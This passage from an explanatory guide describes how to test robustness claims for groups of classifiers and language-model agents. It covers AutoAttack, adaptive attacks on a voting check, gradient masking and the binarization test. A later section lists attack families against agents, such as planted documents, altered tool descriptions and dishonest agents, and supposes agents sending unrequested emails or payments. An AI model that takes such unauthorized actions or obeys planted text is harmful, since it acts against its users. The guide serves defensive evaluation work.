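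The 95% confidence interval for the paired gain runs from about 2.1 to 5.9 points. Its lower end is just above the 2 points that the tester required, so the claim passes on these figures. But with 1,000 images and a true gain of 4 points, the whole interval would be above 2 points only about half the time. The tester needs about 2,000 images to raise that chance to 80%.

These intervals account for chance in the choice of images but not in the training of the models. To show that the method works, and not just this particular set of five networks, a designer has to train the whole set several times from different random starting values. Suppose five repetitions gave gains of 4, 1, 5, −1 and 3 points. The average is 2.4, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 5.4, so the method might have no benefit. Few designers repeat the training, probably because five repetitions take five times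 as much computing as one.

### AutoAttack and its limits

So far the tester has used an attack designed for the plain vote, which takes no account of the check. The obvious next step is a standard suite of attacks. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has four components:

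1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. It uses cross-entropy, the loss that designers normally use in training.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine targets.
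4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

The second component has its own loss because cross-entropy can fail for a trivial reason. If a designer multiplies all of a model's scores by 100, its labels stay the same, but the probability of the chosen label may round to exactly one and the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is

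$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the correct label first, the loss is −0.5. With scores of 1,000, 600 and 200 it is still −0.5. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator but also ignores such rescaling.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. This matters because a single attack can fail badly. On one of the models that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 89% under the first attack and 0% under the second. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.4% and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers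 reported for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it can overestimate the robustness of a system whose models check one another. Three of its components follow gradients, and a rule that counts labels has none. Its Square Attack component needs no gradient, but it needs scores that change slightly when the image does. Gradients can be masked even in a system without votes, rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes gradient masking in a classifier whose added denoising layers are fully differentiable, and notes that there is little research on AutoAttack's weaknesses. AutoAttack also greatly overestimated the robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

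### An attack on the check itself

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to ask what attack could defeat the defence, and then to try it. If four of the five classifiers agree on a wrong label, the second look never happens, so the attacker first searches for a perturbation that makes any four agree on one. If that fails, the attacker tries to make the wrong label win across the original and all ten shifted copies. Both searches use a joint loss, with a smooth substitute wherever the rule blocks the gradient.

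The tester should add some attacks of different kinds:

- Transfer attacks use perturbations made for similar models. Every perturbation that succeeded against one system in the series should also go to all the others.
- Query attacks observe only the system's output. Some need its scores, while others, such as the boundary attack, need only the final label and therefore work on a vote. They are slow, and Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 queries per image is not unusual.
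- Restarts repeat a gradient attack from new random points within the budget. In earlier work, ten or more starting points had proved effective.

An image counts as correct only if all of these attacks fail on it. Scoring each attack separately and reporting the lowest score would overstate robustness, because attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images.

Suppose the new attacks reduce the accuracy of the system with the check from 52% to 47%, while the plain vote stays at 48% after an equally hard search. The system with the check now gets 45 images right that the vote gets wrong, but misclassifies 55 that the vote gets right. The gain is −1 point, with an interval from about −3 to 1. The whole interval lies below 2 points, so the claim is false by the rule the tester wrote down at the start.

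The check could end up worse than the vote because the plain vote uses shifted copies of every image, whereas the attacker can prevent the system with the check from using any. If the attack had stopped at 50%, with 60 images saved and 40 lost, the interval would have run from about 0 to 4 points, and the test would have been inconclusive.

### Giving every system an equally hard attack

Attacking one system harder than the other can bias the comparison in either direction. If a tester spends three weeks attacking the system in which models check one another and an afternoon attacking a plain vote among models, the vote will look more robust than it is. Most designers have a motive to attack the vote harder, since that makes their own system look better. The tester therefore has to account for the effort spent attacking each system.

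Computation is the easier part to measure. The larger single model in the series uses as much computation as the group, so attacking either for the same number of steps takes roughly the same computation. Attacking the small models in the first two rows takes less. The test should increase the number of steps against every system until its accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

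In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measure effort in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through a model as one query. With a limit on the change to each pixel, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image across 13 models, with the fewest on the weakest models. They instead assembled attack suites with fixed query budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000. Their attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so the results give robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

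The full curve matters because the order of two systems can change along it. When Scionis and colleagues ranked ten ImageNet models with AutoAttack at different limits on the change per pixel, every model moved by at least two places. For the five classifiers, a check might add 3 points at 4/255 and nothing at 8/255. Both results are worth reporting, but only the second bears on the claim as the tester worded it.

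Fixed budgets also let the tester stop early, which can save a good deal of money, because more queries can only lower a system's curve. If the system with the check after 4,000 queries is already below the plain vote after 12,000 at every perturbation budget, further attacks on the check cannot reverse the result. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model.

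Scionis and colleagues' suites contain only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that these do not accurately measure the robustness of defences with non-differentiable parts. Voting is non-differentiable, and so is the rule that four labels must agree. The suites are suitable for testing the single models and can be a starting point for testing the groups, but the groups also need attacks designed for them.

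Human ingenuity is harder to equalise. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) reduces its role by having a program build the suite of attacks. The program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that produce the most new successes per step. The resulting suites did at least as well as earlier ones against all but one of 45 leading defences, and for 29 of them found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had found before. But the program can choose only from the attacks it has. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen of the defences they broke, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A practical test would therefore give the same people the same number of days to attack each system, and record how many attack variants they tried.

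### Checking that the attack works

When an attack fails, either the system is robust or the attack is faulty. Some inexpensive checks help to tell these apart. Most of those in the table come from Carlini and colleagues:

| What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Raises the perturbation budget in stages | Accuracy never rises, and eventually reaches zero |
| Doubles the number of steps | Accuracy hardly changes, and certainly does not rise |
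| Replaces one large step with many small ones | Accuracy falls |
| Runs an attack that uses no gradients | It finds few successes that the gradient attacks missed |
| Tries 10,000 or more random perturbations per image | They succeed less often than the gradient attacks |
| Switches off any randomness in the system | The attack succeeds more easily |
| Replaces all five classifiers with copies of one | The system scores the same as that classifier alone |

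If a system still classifies 20% of images correctly when the attacker can change them without limit, the attack is failing to find perturbations that must exist. A gradient-free attack that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail is a strong sign of gradient masking.

The last row applies only to groups of models. Five copies of one classifier always agree, so the check never triggers. If the system still seems more robust than the single classifier, the extra code is obstructing the attack.

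Passing every check does not prove the attack adequate. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

A more demanding control is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a standard procedure called the binarization test. For each test image, the tester does the following:

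1. Draw some random points well inside the perturbation budget around the image, and at least one point exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and the inner points and another label to the points at the edge.
3. Confirm that the new layer separates the two sets perfectly. The points at the edge are then successful perturbations within the budget, so at least one certainly exists.
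4. Run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it finds one.
5. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack took steps, to see how easy the task was.

A sound attack should succeed on nearly every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% and also required the attack to do much better than random guessing. They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences that later attacks had shown to be much weaker than their designers reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test.

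For one of these defences, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because a coding mistake let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, it found the weakness every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

Systems that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted points. An attack that ignores the detector may pass this version if the detector seldom rejects anything in the altered task, so in the inverted version the attack must find planted points that the detector rejects. An attack must take the detector into account to pass both versions.

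The tester can adapt the test to the five classifiers by giving each one a new last layer, training all five new layers on the same inner and edge points, and leaving the checking rule unchanged. Zimmermann and colleagues similarly trained a group of new output layers for one ensemble among the thirteen defences. At the planted points all five classifiers agree on the wrong label, so the check doesn't trigger. If the attack cannot find this shared weakness, which is known to exist, its failure to find one in the original system is very weak evidence of robustness.

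The test cannot catch every mistake. One faulty evaluation passed because its attack worked. But the designers had given the attack the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label, so on some images the attack corrected the classifier's error.

### Testing language-model agents

Most of this also applies to groups of language models, but text has no agreed measure of perturbation size and no attack as reliable as PGD. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

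The tester can define the attacker's budget as the number of documents, agents, words and attempts the attacker controls. Every system in the series must face the same conditions. The single agent should be able to search every document collection that the group can, which the single agent in MADBench could not. It should also have the same permissions as the group and as many tokens as the whole group. The plain vote should combine independent answers using the same total amount of compute.

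The attacks should come from separate families, such as misspelled questions, planted documents, altered tool descriptions and dishonest agents. The designer may study some families while building the system. The tester holds back the others until the design is final, to find out whether the system can do more than recognise familiar attacks. The held-back attacks are fixed in advance, so the tester also needs an attacker who can see how the finished system responds and adapt.

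The test should include human attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of tasks and defences, the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

Language models give different answers on different runs, so one run per task is not enough. But repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Suppose the tester runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between two runs of one task is 0.5. The 1,000 runs then give as much information as about 182 independent runs, by the formula that Kohli used for voters. The tester should therefore average the runs within each task and then compare the systems task by task. Adding tasks usually improves the comparison more than adding runs per task.

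The average also hides what a persistent attacker can do. If an attack succeeds on 2% of runs, an attacker who may try ten times succeeds at least once with a probability of

$$1-0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

The tester should report this figure as well as the average when the attacker can retry without consequences.

The test should count unauthorized actions as well as correct answers. Suppose that under attack a group of models answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but in 15 of those cases it also sends an email or a payment that the user did not request. It has completed 65 tasks correctly and safely. A single agent that answers 70 correctly, but takes an unauthorized action in two of those cases, has completed 68. The group gives ten more correct answers but completes three fewer tasks correctly and safely. Refusals and unfinished tasks should be reported separately.

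Language models are the cheapest graders, but Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable, partly because crafted text can fool them, and checked their own successful attacks by hand. Graders should not be told which system produced an answer. They should also not be the same model as any agent in the group, because models tend to overrate answers that resemble their own.

Ideally, people who did not build the system should attack it, because a designer who has spent a year on a check is not well placed to try to break it. Outside attackers need the code, the prompts and the exact models, or they will waste time rebuilding the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference, and according to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. They also estimated that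 for every ten papers that proposed a defence, only one set out to re-examine existing ones.

### Do real attackers know this much?

Many designers object that nobody outside the laboratory has the weights of all five classifiers. The objection has been made most forcefully in network security, where companies use machine learning to spot intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that a real intruder cannot see a deployed model's gradients or get answers to queries, and has little room to make arbitrary changes because the features of network traffic constrain one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports a slogan from Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." The 2026 paper cites their finding that there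 is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar view after reviewing supposedly real-world attacks, most from MITRE's catalogue. Academics had staged some of these attacks without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry them out. The paper argues that in many cases the defender could have managed the risk with ordinary measures outside machine learning.

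These are good reasons not to spend money on a defence that nobody needs, but weaker reasons to trust one that an attacker with full knowledge would break. An attacker without gradients could still try random changes and keep the best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that try to break image defences, gradient-free search alone is often sufficient. Full knowledge may also be less unusual than it sounds, because designers often build groups from ready-made models, as Chow and colleagues did, and an attacker may be able to download the same ones.

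Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption by citing a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The weights of five classifiers do not fit this description well, because replacing them means training five new models, and Mahmood and colleagues showed that an attacker who queries a system can train a substitute close enough to the original to use in attacking it.

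If the attacker is given full knowledge of the system, the tester also needs only one demanding test and does not have to guess what each future attacker will find out. A system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

A designer who finds that test too strict can make a narrower claim, provided that it states the limits. For the five classifiers it might read:

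> The check raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 2 points over a plain vote with the same data and computation. The attacker knows the checking rule but not the weights, can submit at most 10,000 images, sees only the final label, and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range.

The tester would then run query attacks within that limit and transfer attacks from substitute models, but no attack that uses the real weights. The claim could be true even though the attack with full knowledge brought the system down to 47%. It would stop applying if the weights leaked, and the designer should tell users so.

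If the broader claim fails, the designer cannot use the original 52% as evidence for the narrower one. That figure came from an attack designed without regard to the check, and even an attacker without the weights could take the check into account. The narrower claim needs its own test, on images the designer has not already used.
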